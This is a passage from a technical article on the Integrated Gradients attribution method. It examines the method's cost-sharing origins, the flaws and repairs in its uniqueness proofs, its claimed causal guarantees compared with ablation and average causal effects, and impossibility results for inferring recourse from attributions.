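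The difference comes from where each network puts the constant −1, which creates a range over which $x_1$ rises but the output does not. In $f$, this range arises in the outer ReLU and lowers the slope for both features. In $g$, it arises in the ReLU that belongs to $x_1$ and lowers the slope for $x_1$ alone. The paper writes the failure of the chain rule as an inequality between ratios along a single chain of units, but those ratios cancel, so the rule holds there. The failure arises where several features feed the same unit.

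We can also join the two networks into one that computes $f - g$, which is zero for every input. DeepLIFT still gives $x_1$ a score of −0.5 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5, which breaks sensitivity (b). If we measure $x_2$ in units a third as large, so that its value is also 3, the two features are interchangeable and have equal values but still get different scores, which breaks symmetry.

Sundararajan and colleagues object to such differences because training can arrive at either set of weights by chance. LRP also scores $f$ and $g$ differently. Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, are flawed in another way because they always give $x_2$ a score of zero in $f$, although raising $x_2$ can lower the output.

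### Sharing a cost

IG's formula is much older than deep learning. Suppose several customers share a facility whose total cost $C(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ depends on how much each of them uses. A pricing rule that goes back to Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games* lets all the demands grow from zero in fixed proportions and charges each customer the average marginal cost along the way:

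$$p_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial C(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

A customer who uses $x_i$ units pays $x_i p_i$. This equals the IG score for feature $i$ with a baseline of zero, where $F$ is the cost function and the features are the demands.

In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two customers demand 5 and 1 units, and the total cost is $(x_1 + x_2)^3 = 216$. The Aumann–Shapley price is 36 per unit for both customers, so they pay 180 and 36. Under the Shapley value they pay 170 and 46. The smaller customer pays more under the Shapley value because it comes last in one of the two orders of arrival, when each added unit costs the most, and its single unit then adds 91.

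Sundararajan and Najmi also explain how the two rules are related. They divide each customer's demand into many small equal parts and apply the Shapley value to the parts. When the parts are added in a random order, all the customers' demands grow in roughly the same proportions, and the route gets closer to a straight line as the number of parts increases. For a smooth cost function, the shares then approach the Aumann–Shapley shares.

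Economists had proved uniqueness theorems for this pricing rule long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) lists nine papers that uniquely characterize the rule using different sets of axioms.

### The uniqueness argument of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues took their own uniqueness argument partly from this literature. It begins with path methods. Any smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input gives an attribution,

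$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha,$$

and IG is the case where the path is straight. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give a helpful picture for the product $x_1 x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we draw the path in the square, the area under it is the score of $x_1$ and the area above it is the score of $x_2$. The scores always sum to 1, and the path decides the split.

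The 2017 paper cites a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing. As the paper puts it, path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness.

Symmetry is then supposed to select the straight line. Suppose two features have equal values at the start and end of a path, but $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ for part of the way. We can choose a function that behaves like $x_1x_2$ on that stretch and stays constant elsewhere. The path runs below the diagonal of the square, so $x_1$ gets less area than $x_2$, although the features are interchangeable. A path avoids this only if it keeps the two features equal throughout.

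Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged one exception. An average over several paths satisfies the same axioms, and the Shapley value is such an average, with one path for every order in which the features can be changed one at a time. They preferred a single path for practical reasons. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one order needs 10,000 runs of the network. Those runs also use images that mix pixels from the photograph with black ones, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

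IG and the Shapley value can give different attributions. Consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, the features are $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller. The derivative is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and IG gives (1, 0). The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can switch from baseline to input values. If $x_1$ switches first, the minimum stays at 0 until $x_2$ switches, so $x_2$ gets the full 1. In the other order $x_1$ gets it, so the average is (½, ½).

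IG credits the bottleneck, $x_1$, because at (1, 3) a small change in $x_2$ does not change the output. The Shapley value reflects that resetting either feature to zero would reduce the output to zero. The 2017 paper calls the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Sundararajan and Najmi return to the example with the input (5, 1) and mistakenly report Shapley scores of 2.5 and −1.5; their own definition gives ½ each.

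However, each method has a property that the other lacks, so the choice is not only a matter of taste. The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity: if the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising the feature never lowers its score. IG violates this in the example. When $x_2$ stays at 3 and $x_1$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the output rises from 2.9 to 3, but the IG score of $x_1$ drops from 2.9 to 0 because $x_2$ now limits the output. The Shapley score of $x_1$ rises from 1.45 to 1.5.

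IG satisfies proportionality. If the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value, as in the cost example. Sundararajan and Najmi argued that each method is the only one to satisfy its own property together with linearity, sensitivity (b), symmetry and an axiom about units of measurement.

### Where the proofs fail

These arguments apply theorems about costs to neural networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found that this is not valid. A cost never falls when demand rises, and Friedman's theorem allows only shares that are zero or positive. Under these conditions, the methods that satisfy the axioms are exactly the weighted averages of attributions along monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.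 But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and then methods that use non-monotone paths also satisfy the axioms.

The counterexample is the product $x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). It uses a non-monotone path that goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). In the second step, the change in $x_1$ raises the product by 1, and in the third, the change in $x_2$ lowers it by 1. The scores are therefore (1, −1), whereas every monotone path gives (0, 0). Yet attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms in the 2017 claim.

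A path can also loop before it reaches its endpoint. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature a score of ½. Each clockwise lap of the unit square before that line adds 1 to the score of $x_1$ and subtracts 1 from the score of $x_2$. After a hundred laps, the scores are 100.5 and −99.5, which still sum to 1, and the method still satisfies the four axioms.

The detour also undermines the claim that completeness implies sensitivity (a), which both the 2017 paper and Sarpong and Commey's survey make. The function $x_1(1 - x_2)$ is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0), and these points differ only in $x_1$. But along the detour the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to return to 0, so $x_2$ gets a score of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the implication does hold for IG and for all monotone paths.

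They repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values to their actual values. With this addition, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are again exactly the averages of monotone paths. The proof adds a linear function to $F$, steep enough that the sum never falls. Friedman's theorem covers the sum, and linearity lets us subtract the linear function's scores afterwards. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along the corners of the function. Without the extra axiom, nobody knows whether methods other than averages of paths satisfy the original four axioms. The extra axiom also closes the same gap in Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness claims.

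Lerma and Lucas found a separate problem in the symmetry step. Symmetry constrains the path only for features that have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. In the toy network at (2, 3), the two features finish at different values, so symmetry places no restriction on the path. They construct a symmetry-preserving rule that uses the straight line when the values match and a curve when they do not. They admit the rule is artificial and see no reason to use it in place of IG, but it disproves the claim that IG is the only symmetry-preserving path method.

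Less artificial rules do the same. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network and proves that interchangeable features with equal values still move together. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes a similar argument for paths that follow a geometry derived from the network. Methods that adapt the path usually lose linearity, because $F$, $G$ and $F + G$ may each get a different path, and then the scores for $F$ and $G$ need not add up to the scores for $F + G$.

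Lerma and Lucas also tightened the conditions for completeness. A function can have derivatives almost everywhere and still not qualify, because the path may lie entirely where the derivatives don't exist. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a corner all along the diagonal, so its IG scores are undefined on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

### Versions that hold

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap in the symmetry step with affine scale invariance, the axiom about units that Sundararajan and Najmi had used. It requires that scores stay the same if we measure a temperature in Celsius instead of Fahrenheit and adjust the network to match. By changing units, we can turn any baseline into $(0, \ldots, 0)$ and any input into $(1, \ldots, 1)$, provided every feature differs between the two. The path from any baseline to any such input must therefore be a shifted and rescaled copy of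 the path from $(0, \ldots, 0)$ to $(1, \ldots, 1)$. On that path, all features start equal and finish equal, so symmetry requires them to move together, which makes the path straight. Shifting and rescaling keep it straight, so the other paths are straight too. Lerma and Lucas's curve violates affine scale invariance because its bend depends on the features' values.

This theorem singles out IG among methods that follow one monotone path. It does not exclude the Shapley value, which also satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance but averages over many paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other three theorems drop the assumption of a path altogether and exclude the Shapley value by means of a stronger axiom:

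- *Proportionality*, together with linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance and non-decreasing positivity. They concede that proportionality looks more sensible for costs than for the features of a network.
- *Symmetric monotonicity*, together with linearity, completeness and sensitivity (b). If one feature's slope is at least as steep as another's everywhere between baseline and input, its score per unit of change must be at least as large. The comparison may be between features of two different functions.
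- A rule for products of powers, together with a continuity condition. For $x_1^{100} x_2$ at (2, 2) from (0, 0), IG gives $x_1$ 100 of every 101 parts, because $x_1$ appears 100 times in the multiplication. The Shapley value gives each feature half.

The theorem about powers covers only smooth functions that equal their Taylor series, which excludes ReLU networks. The other two theorems cover ReLU networks wherever IG is defined. For these networks, the theorem that uses symmetric monotonicity needs either a slightly stronger version of that axiom or non-decreasing positivity as an additional axiom.

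IG is unique only under added conditions, because it is not the only method that satisfies the 2017 axioms. Among methods that use a single monotone path, it is the only one that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. Among all methods, it is unique if one also accepts either proportionality or symmetric monotonicity, along with the axioms that accompany each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is one best method. Economists have shown that no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property, and a user who insists on demand monotonicity has good reason to choose the Shapley value.

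Apollo Research's blog post *Interpretability* proposes another argument for the straight-line path in hidden layers. The coordinates of a hidden layer are often arbitrary, so we can rotate them until the layer's vector of values lies along a single axis. The post's extra axiom gives all the credit to that axis, since the other coordinates are zero. With a baseline of zero, the straight line stays on the axis, while any other monotone path leaves it. The proof sketch relies on the uncorrected form of Friedman's theorem, so it too needs non-decreasing positivity or something like it. One commenter rejected completeness, doubting that any sensible method could satisfy it. A reply argued that scores hardly count as attributions without some such limit on their size.

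Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that, for a nearly linear function, any method with completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity gives nearly the same scores as the gradient times the change in each feature. Their bound on the difference grows with the number of features and the function's maximum curvature, so it is weak for image classifiers, which have many thousands of features and saturate. They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing the corners, but the bound grows without limit as the smoothed corners get sharper, because the curvature does too. IG and gradient × input differ widely in ordinary networks, as the experiments with bias terms showed. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside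 it.

In the newest theorem, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026, *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*) prove that once the path is fixed, the path integral is the only acceptable formula for dividing credit among the features. Their main assumption is that a feature's score depends only on its own trace, meaning its derivative times its speed at each point of the path. The proof uses a second function in which this feature has the same trace and all the others have a trace of zero. The feature must get the same score there and the others must get nothing, so completeness makes its score equal to the integral of its trace. The result rests mostly on the assumption about traces, but that assumption is natural for a method that follows a path.

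Zhang and colleagues choose the path that most efficiently moves a whole distribution of reference inputs to the distribution of real data. In the ideal case, the paths are straight lines, and the method becomes IG with a different baseline for each input. The uniqueness theorems for IG don't determine the baseline. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the IG scores from (½, ½) to (0, 1), and both sets of scores satisfy every axiom.

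## What the causal guarantee says

The axioms define how to divide a change in output among features and don't refer to causes. The claim that IG carries causal guarantees comes from researchers at Stanford University, who derived one causal meaning for a single IG score and another for the total of the scores. The total equals the exact effect of an intervention, but a single score usually doesn't.

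### The source of the claim

In a recorded lecture on natural language understanding, *Analysis Methods for NLU, Part 3* (2023), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts says twice that IG offers causal guarantees. Researchers can apply both IG and probes to any hidden layer, but he says IG adds "causal guarantees that our attributions relate to the causal efficacy of neurons". He is more guarded in his summary, where he calls attributions "okay characterizations" of a network's representations, because each unit gets only one number and the analyst has to guess why the unit matters.

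The phrase "relate to" does not specify what is guaranteed. In a 2021 talk on joint work with Geiger and colleagues, Potts used "guarantees" to mean something much stronger: knowing how a model will behave because one understands its causal structure. His examples were imaginary models that classify number words as even or odd. One has memorised five numbers and outputs "odd" for everything else, so it passes a test on those five but fails on "twenty two". Another looks up only the last word in a table that contains only "one" to "nine", so it classifies "twenty two" correctly but fails on "sixteen". Anyone who knew these mechanisms could predict the failures without running the models. An IG attribution applies to one input and one baseline, and its guarantee does not extend to inputs that the researcher has not tried.

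Others have repeated the claim without saying which effects it covers. In the short survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, Zhang (2024) states only that IG "can compute causal effects". The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) list "causal guarantees of importance" as a strength of component attribution, a heading that covers both activation patching and gradient-based estimates of its results. Patching deserves the description because it measures the effect directly, but a gradient-based estimate of that effect can be wrong.

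### An average of small interventions

The precise version of the claim is in an appendix to the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues, who write that IG has an "unambiguous causal interpretation". They start from the definition of a derivative. Let $x^{\alpha}$ be the point at position $\alpha$ on the line from baseline to input, and let $x^{\alpha,\epsilon}$ be the same point with feature $i$ raised by $\epsilon$. Then

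$$\frac{\partial F(x^{\alpha})}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{F(x^{\alpha,\epsilon}) - F(x^{\alpha})}{\epsilon}.$$

The numerator compares two runs of the network that differ by one intervention. In statistics this difference is the individual causal effect of raising feature $i$ by $\epsilon$, for the particular input $x^{\alpha}$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ turns it into an effect per unit of change, and the limit makes the intervention vanishingly small. Substituting this into the formula for IG gives

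$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{F(x^{\alpha,\epsilon}) - F(x^{\alpha})}{\epsilon}\, d\alpha.$$

An IG score is therefore the average limiting causal effect of the feature along the line, multiplied by the distance the feature moves.

In the toy network at (2, 3), raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 halfway along the line. Nine-tenths of the way along, where the hidden unit is on, the same intervention raises it by 0.3. The score of 2.8 for $x_1$ comes from averaging effects like these.

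The derivation is correct, but it only rewrites the definition of IG. It shows that each score consists of causal effects, not that the score is itself the effect of an intervention someone could carry out and check. The 2.8 combines the effects of infinitely many tiny interventions, each on a different input, and most of those inputs may never occur when the network is in use. Geiger and colleagues don't claim more than this. They add that the scores leave out things we may want to know about causal structure, and they construct two units with different roles but equal scores.

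### Values from another input

Geiger and colleagues later connected IG to an intervention that researchers do carry out. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define IG for a group of units inside a network while the input $x$ stays fixed. Let $y$ be the group's actual values and $y'$ its baseline values, and write $F(x; y)$ for the output when the network receives $x$ and the researcher sets the group to $y$. The score of unit $i$ is

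$$\text{IG}_i(y, y') = (y_i - y_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x;\, y' + \delta (y - y')\big)}{\partial y_i}\, d\delta.$$

By completeness, the scores of the group add up to $F(x; y) - F(x; y')$.

The baseline for hidden units is usually zero. Remark 51 of the paper uses the values that the group takes on a different input instead. Setting the group to those values is an interchange intervention, so rearranging the sum gives its result:

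$$F(x; y') = F(x) - \sum_i \text{IG}_i(y, y').$$

Suppose a group has two units, $u$ and $v$, and the network outputs their product. On the current input they equal 3 and 4, so the output is 12. On the baseline input they equal 1 and 2. As $u$ rises from 1 to 3, $v$ averages 3, so the score of $u$ is $2 \times 3 = 6$. As $v$ rises from 2 to 4, $u$ averages 2, so the score of $v$ is $2 \times 2 = 4$. The scores add up to 10, which is how much the output falls, from 12 to 2, when we replace both values with their baseline values.

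The separate scores don't predict what happens when we replace one value. Replacing $u$ alone gives $1 \times 4 = 4$, a drop of 8, but the score of $u$ was 6. Replacing $v$ alone gives $3 \times 2 = 6$, a drop of 6, but the score of $v$ was 4. To get the effect of $u$ alone from IG, we have to make $u$ the whole group and hold $v$ at 4. The score of $u$ is then $2 \times 4 = 8$. So a unit's score can depend on which other units move with it, even when the input and the unit's baseline value stay the same.

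Geiger and colleagues note that computing integrals would be an inefficient way to perform interchange interventions. Performing the intervention directly takes two runs and gives an exact result, while IG needs many gradients to approximate it. IG also divides the effect among the units, but their remark provides no guarantee about that division.

The remark follows from completeness alone, so it also holds for the Shapley value, DeepLIFT and every path method. This includes even the path that circles the unit square a hundred times, which gives scores of 100.5 and −99.5.

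### What follows from the proofs

The sum of the scores is the exact effect of changing every feature from its baseline value to its actual value at once. This holds for any network that meets the mild conditions on its derivatives, however nonlinear it is. In *Causal Abstraction*, this quantity is the total causal effect of the change. It can be computed without IG by running the network twice, once with the baseline values and once with the actual values.

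If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's integrated gradients score equals the effect of ablating it. Gradient × input lacks this property because it can give zero when the output is saturated.

IG also gives exact ablation effects when many features differ, as long as they don't interact. Suppose the output is a sum of separate functions, such as $F = x_1^2 + x_2^3$. The derivative for $x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, so moving $x_2 $ at the same time doesn't change the score for $x_1$. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives each feature a score of 1, and setting either feature to 0 lowers the output by 1, whereas the gradient at the input is (2, 3). IG is also useful here because the same set of gradients gives the ablation effects of all the features. Any difference between an IG score and an ablation effect must come from interactions between features.

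Finally, IG gives a score of zero to any unit that the output does not depend on. Potts uses this property to contrast IG with probes, and a small network that Geiger and colleagues built in 2021 illustrates the contrast. The network adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its hidden units compute $i + j$, $i + j + k$ and $k$, but the output copies the second unit and multiplies the others by zero. A probe can read $i + j$ perfectly from the first unit, although changing that unit never affects the output. For the input (1, 2, 3) and a baseline of zero, IG gives the three units scores of 0, 6 and 0. The plain gradient also gives the two unused units zero, with values of 0, 1 and 0.

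A unit that the output ignores always scores zero, so a non-zero score proves that the output depends on the unit somewhere on the line. A unit that the output does depend on can also score zero, because positive and negative effects along the line can cancel. Testing every unit with interchange interventions takes too long in a large model, so Stanford AI Lab's post *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* suggests attribution as a heuristic for ruling out units that seem to contribute nothing. It should stay a heuristic, because cancellation can lead it to discard a unit that matters.

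### Two products

None of these results implies that each score equals the feature's ablation effect. A simple counterexample is $F = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). IG gives each feature ½, but setting either feature to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each ablation effect is 1.

IG's scores are a reasonable way to share credit, since the features play identical roles and the output rose by 1, but they are wrong as predictions of the effect of removing a feature. Any other complete method would also get at least one prediction wrong, because the ablation effects add up to 2 and complete scores must add up to 1.

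In the next example, IG gives a feature a score of 0 even though ablating it changes the output. Let $F = x_1(2x_2 - 1)$, again at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. The derivative for $x_1$ is $2x_2 - 1$, which on the line equals $2\alpha - 1$. It rises steadily from −1 to 1, so it averages 0 and the score of $x_1$ is 0. The derivative for $x_2$ is $2x_1$, or $2\alpha$ on the line, which averages 1. IG therefore gives (0, 1). But setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, an ablation effect of 1, and setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers it from 1 to −1, an effect of 2.

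We can read this function as a crude model of sentiment. Let $x_1$ be the strength of a word of praise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the sentence affirms the praise and 0 if it negates it. Praise then raises the output in an affirmative sentence and lowers it in a negated one. For an affirmative sentence with strong praise, IG credits the whole output to the affirmation and none to the praise, even though the output would be zero without the praise. The praise gets no credit because the baseline has $x_2 = 0$. On the first half of the line from the baseline to the input, $x_2$ is below 1/2, so more praise lowers the output by exactly as much as it raises it on the second half.

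The plain gradient at the input is (1, 2), which matches both ablation effects. It also matches in the first example, where it is (1, 1). These match because both functions are linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so the slope stays the same as one feature goes to zero.

### The gradient as a causal effect

The derivation by Geiger and colleagues gives no reason to call IG causal but not the gradient, because the gradient at the actual input is one of the limiting effects that IG averages, the one at $\alpha = 1$. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) state in *Neural Network Attributions* that the partial derivative is the individual causal effect of raising a feature by $\epsilon$, divided by $\epsilon$, as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

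They nevertheless write in their introduction that gradients "do not capture the causal influence" of an input. Part of their objection is saturation, which shows only that a small intervention and a large one can have different effects. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues write that gradient-based methods measure causal properties when they satisfy some basic axioms. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the plain gradient is an exact causal effect even though it violates completeness and sensitivity (a).

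What separates the methods is the size of the change they cover and the values they give the other features. For a fair comparison, we multiply the gradient by the feature's change, so that every quantity is an amount of output. We can write the ablation effect as an average too:

$$F(x) - F(x_1, \ldots, x_i', \ldots, x_n) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x_1, \ldots, x_i' + \alpha(x_i - x_i'), \ldots, x_n\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

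Here only feature $i$ changes, and the others keep their actual values. With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. The ablation effect averages the derivative along an edge that ends at the input, IG averages it along the diagonal between them, and the gradient uses only its value at the input.

| Function (baseline zero) | Input | Change in output | Gradient × change | IG | Ablation effects |
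|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| $x_1(2x_2 - 1)$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| $x_1^2 + x_2^3$ | (1, 1) | 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toy network | (2, 3) | 4 | 6, 6 | 2.8, 1.2 | 4, 2 |

The gradient gives the correct ablation effects when the slope is constant along the edge, and IG gives them when the features don't interact. The toy network has both a bend and an interaction, and neither method is right. Trained networks usually have both as well, so we can't tell in advance which method will be closer. The reliable way to measure the effect of removing a feature is to remove it and run the network again. This takes one extra run per feature, which is practical for ten features but not for every pixel in an image, so the approximations are useful.

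### Averaging over other inputs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call IG "perhaps closest to capturing causal influences" among similar methods, but they object that a feature's score still depends on the values of the other features. Their example is the function $y = ab$ with a baseline of (2, 2). At (3, 5), IG scores $a$ at 3.5 and $b$ at 7.5. At (3, 100), the scores are 51 and 245. They find the change in $a$'s score misleading because $a$ has the same value and baseline in both cases, and they attribute the entire change in $y$ to $b$.

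The objection confuses two comparisons. The difference between the outputs at (3, 5) and (3, 100) is due to $b$ alone, and with (3, 5) as the baseline, IG gives $a$ a score of 0 and $b$ a score of 285, the whole difference. But the original scores compare each input with (2, 2), and there the effect of $a$ depends on $b$. Lowering $a$ from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 when $b$ is 5 and by 100 when $b$ is 100. A score for $a$ that ignored $b$ would be wrong for at least one of these inputs.

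Their alternative is the average causal effect, which averages out the other features:

$$\text{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[F \mid do(x_i = \alpha)\big] - \text{baseline}_i.$$

The notation $do(x_i = \alpha)$ means that we set feature $i$ to $\alpha$ by intervention. In principle, we set the feature to $\alpha$ in many data examples, leave the other features unchanged, and average the outputs. The baseline is the mean of these averages over the feature's whole range, unless there is reason to choose a particular reference value. Because the direct calculation is slow and noisy with many features, Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate the network with a second-order expansion around the average input, then fit a polynomial to the results for different values of $\alpha$. The expansion assumes smooth activation functions, though one of their test networks uses ReLUs.

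This produces a curve for each feature instead of a single number. In a network that classifies irises, the curves showed that small petals favour one species, medium petals another and large petals a third, a pattern that an IG attribution for a single flower cannot show.

However, the average causal effect is a poor guide to a feature's effect at a single input. Suppose again that $F = x_1 x_2$, with the two features independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting $x_1$ to 1 gives an average output of ½, and the average over all settings of $x_1$ is ¼, so the average causal effect of $x_1 = 1$ is ¼. This value is the same at the input (1, 1), where setting $x_1$ to 0 would lower the output by 1, and at (1, 0), where changing $x_1$ has no effect on the output.

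Averaging over inputs can hide a feature's effect, just as averaging along a line can. For $F = x_1(2x_2 - 1)$ with the same distribution, the factor $2x_2 - 1$ averages to zero, so the average causal effect of $x_1$ is zero at every value of $x_1$, even though $x_1$ affects the output in almost every individual case.

Average causal effects don't have to add up to the change in output. At (1, 1), the two effects for the product add up to ½, while the output exceeds its average by ¾. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider completeness irrelevant to causal attribution, and they are right for separate interventions. The ablation effects of the product don't add up to the change in output either.

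They also compared their method with IG on a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time. The first three numbers determined the correct label, and the network was right 98.94% of the time. Replacing the third number with random noise changed none of a million predictions, so they concluded that the network ignored it. Their method gave the third number a score of zero, while IG gave it about 0.2. They blamed correlations between the features for IG's result.

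That explanation can't be right as it stands, because IG's formula uses the network, the input and the baseline, but not the distribution of the data. If the network ignored the third number everywhere, IG would have given it zero. Unless there was a numerical error, the output must have responded to it somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. The noise test could easily have missed that response, because it tried only values near zero and counted only changed labels.

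### Attribution as a causal problem

Janzing and colleagues arrived in the same year at the expectation that the average causal effect uses, by way of Shapley values. They wanted to explain how an output differs from the average output, which requires a rule for features that the explanation leaves out. One rule averages over examples that share the known values, as in the version of the Shapley value that breaks several axioms. The other draws the missing features from their usual distribution regardless of the known ones. Janzing and colleagues showed that only the second describes an intervention. If we set the features in a group $T$ to the values $x_T$, the remaining features $X_{\text{rest}}$ keep their usual joint distribution, so

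$$\mathbb{E}\big[F \mid do(X_T = x_T)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_T, X_{\text{rest}})\big].$$

The difference matters even for $F = x_1$, when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. At (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. The Shapley value gives each feature ¼ under the first rule, but gives $x_1$ ½ and $x_2$ zero under the second. IG also gives $x_2$ zero for any baseline, because it changes the inputs without regard to how they vary together in the data.

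The designers of SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, wanted to use the first rule but approximated it with the second, which was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that these changes made the results worse, because the second rule already gave the right quantity.

Both papers assume that setting one input leaves the others unchanged, but the things the inputs describe may affect one another. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) splits a feature's average causal effect into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features. Suppose a network predicts heart disease from exercise and blood pressure, and exercise lowers blood pressure. The direct effect of more exercise is the change in the prediction when exercise increases and the blood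 pressure reading stays fixed. The indirect effect is the change in the prediction when exercise stays fixed and the reading falls by as much as the extra exercise would have lowered it. The paper describes the total effect as the sum of the two, but this can fail when features interact. If the output is $x_1 x_2$ and $x_2$ always copies $x_1$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, while the direct and indirect effects are both 0. Calculating indirect effects requires knowing how the features affect one another in the world. IG doesn't use this knowledge, so its scores omit these effects.

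## What complete attributions cannot tell a user

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would have raised the network's output. The answer depends on how the output behaves near the actual input, but completeness concerns the difference in output between the input and a baseline that may be far away. An applicant who infers the answer from an IG score therefore assumes that the output would keep changing as it did, on average, along the line from the baseline to the input. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for moderately rich classes of models this inference can be no better than random guessing. The result covers complete and linear attribution methods, such as IG and SHAP, and holds however the user interprets the scores.

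### One score, three slopes

A network with one feature shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The function $f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is flat up to 1 and then rises with slope 1. The function $g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ rises to 2 at $x = 1$ and then falls with slope −1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input.

The slope of $f$ is 0 for half the line and 1 for the other half, so it averages ½ and the IG score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$. The slope of $g$ is 2 and then −1, so it also averages ½ and the score is again 1. A third example is the saturated function from earlier, $k(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises to 1 and stays there.

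| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | IG score | Gradient at 2 | Output at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every complete method gives these scores, because the only feature must receive the whole total. Knowing the network's output or the ablation effect doesn't help either, since both are 1 in all three cases. The difficulty therefore comes from comparing the input with a distant baseline, and it can also affect methods that aren't complete.

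Two functions can also have the same slope at the input but very different scores. Suppose a function falls from 0 to −3 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then rises with slope 1. Its value at the input is −2, so its score is −2, even though raising the feature increases the output at the same rate as for $f$.

### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues study two things people try to learn from attributions. One is recourse, meaning which way to change a feature to get a better output, as in the loan example. The other is whether the network relies on a spurious feature, one it should ignore, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray.

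Both can be written as a choice between two hypotheses about the network near the input. Let $x + \delta e_j$ be the input with feature $j$ raised by $\delta$ and everything else unchanged. In the simplest version of recourse, the user has to decide between

$$F(x + \delta e_j) > F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x + \delta e_j) < F(x).$$

To determine whether feature $j$ is spurious, the user has to decide whether the output stays nearly constant as the feature varies between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$. Distinguishing $f$ from $k$ is a problem of this kind, while distinguishing $f$ from $g$ is a recourse problem.

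Two numbers measure how well a user does. In medicine, the sensitivity of a test is the share of ill people it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. (The axioms called sensitivity are unrelated.) Here the user applies some rule to the attribution, perhaps one that involves tossing a coin, and answers "rises" or "falls". Let $q(F)$ be the probability that the rule answers "rises" for network $F$. Then

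$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{F \text{ rises}} q(F), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{F \text{ falls}} \big(1 - q(F)\big).$$

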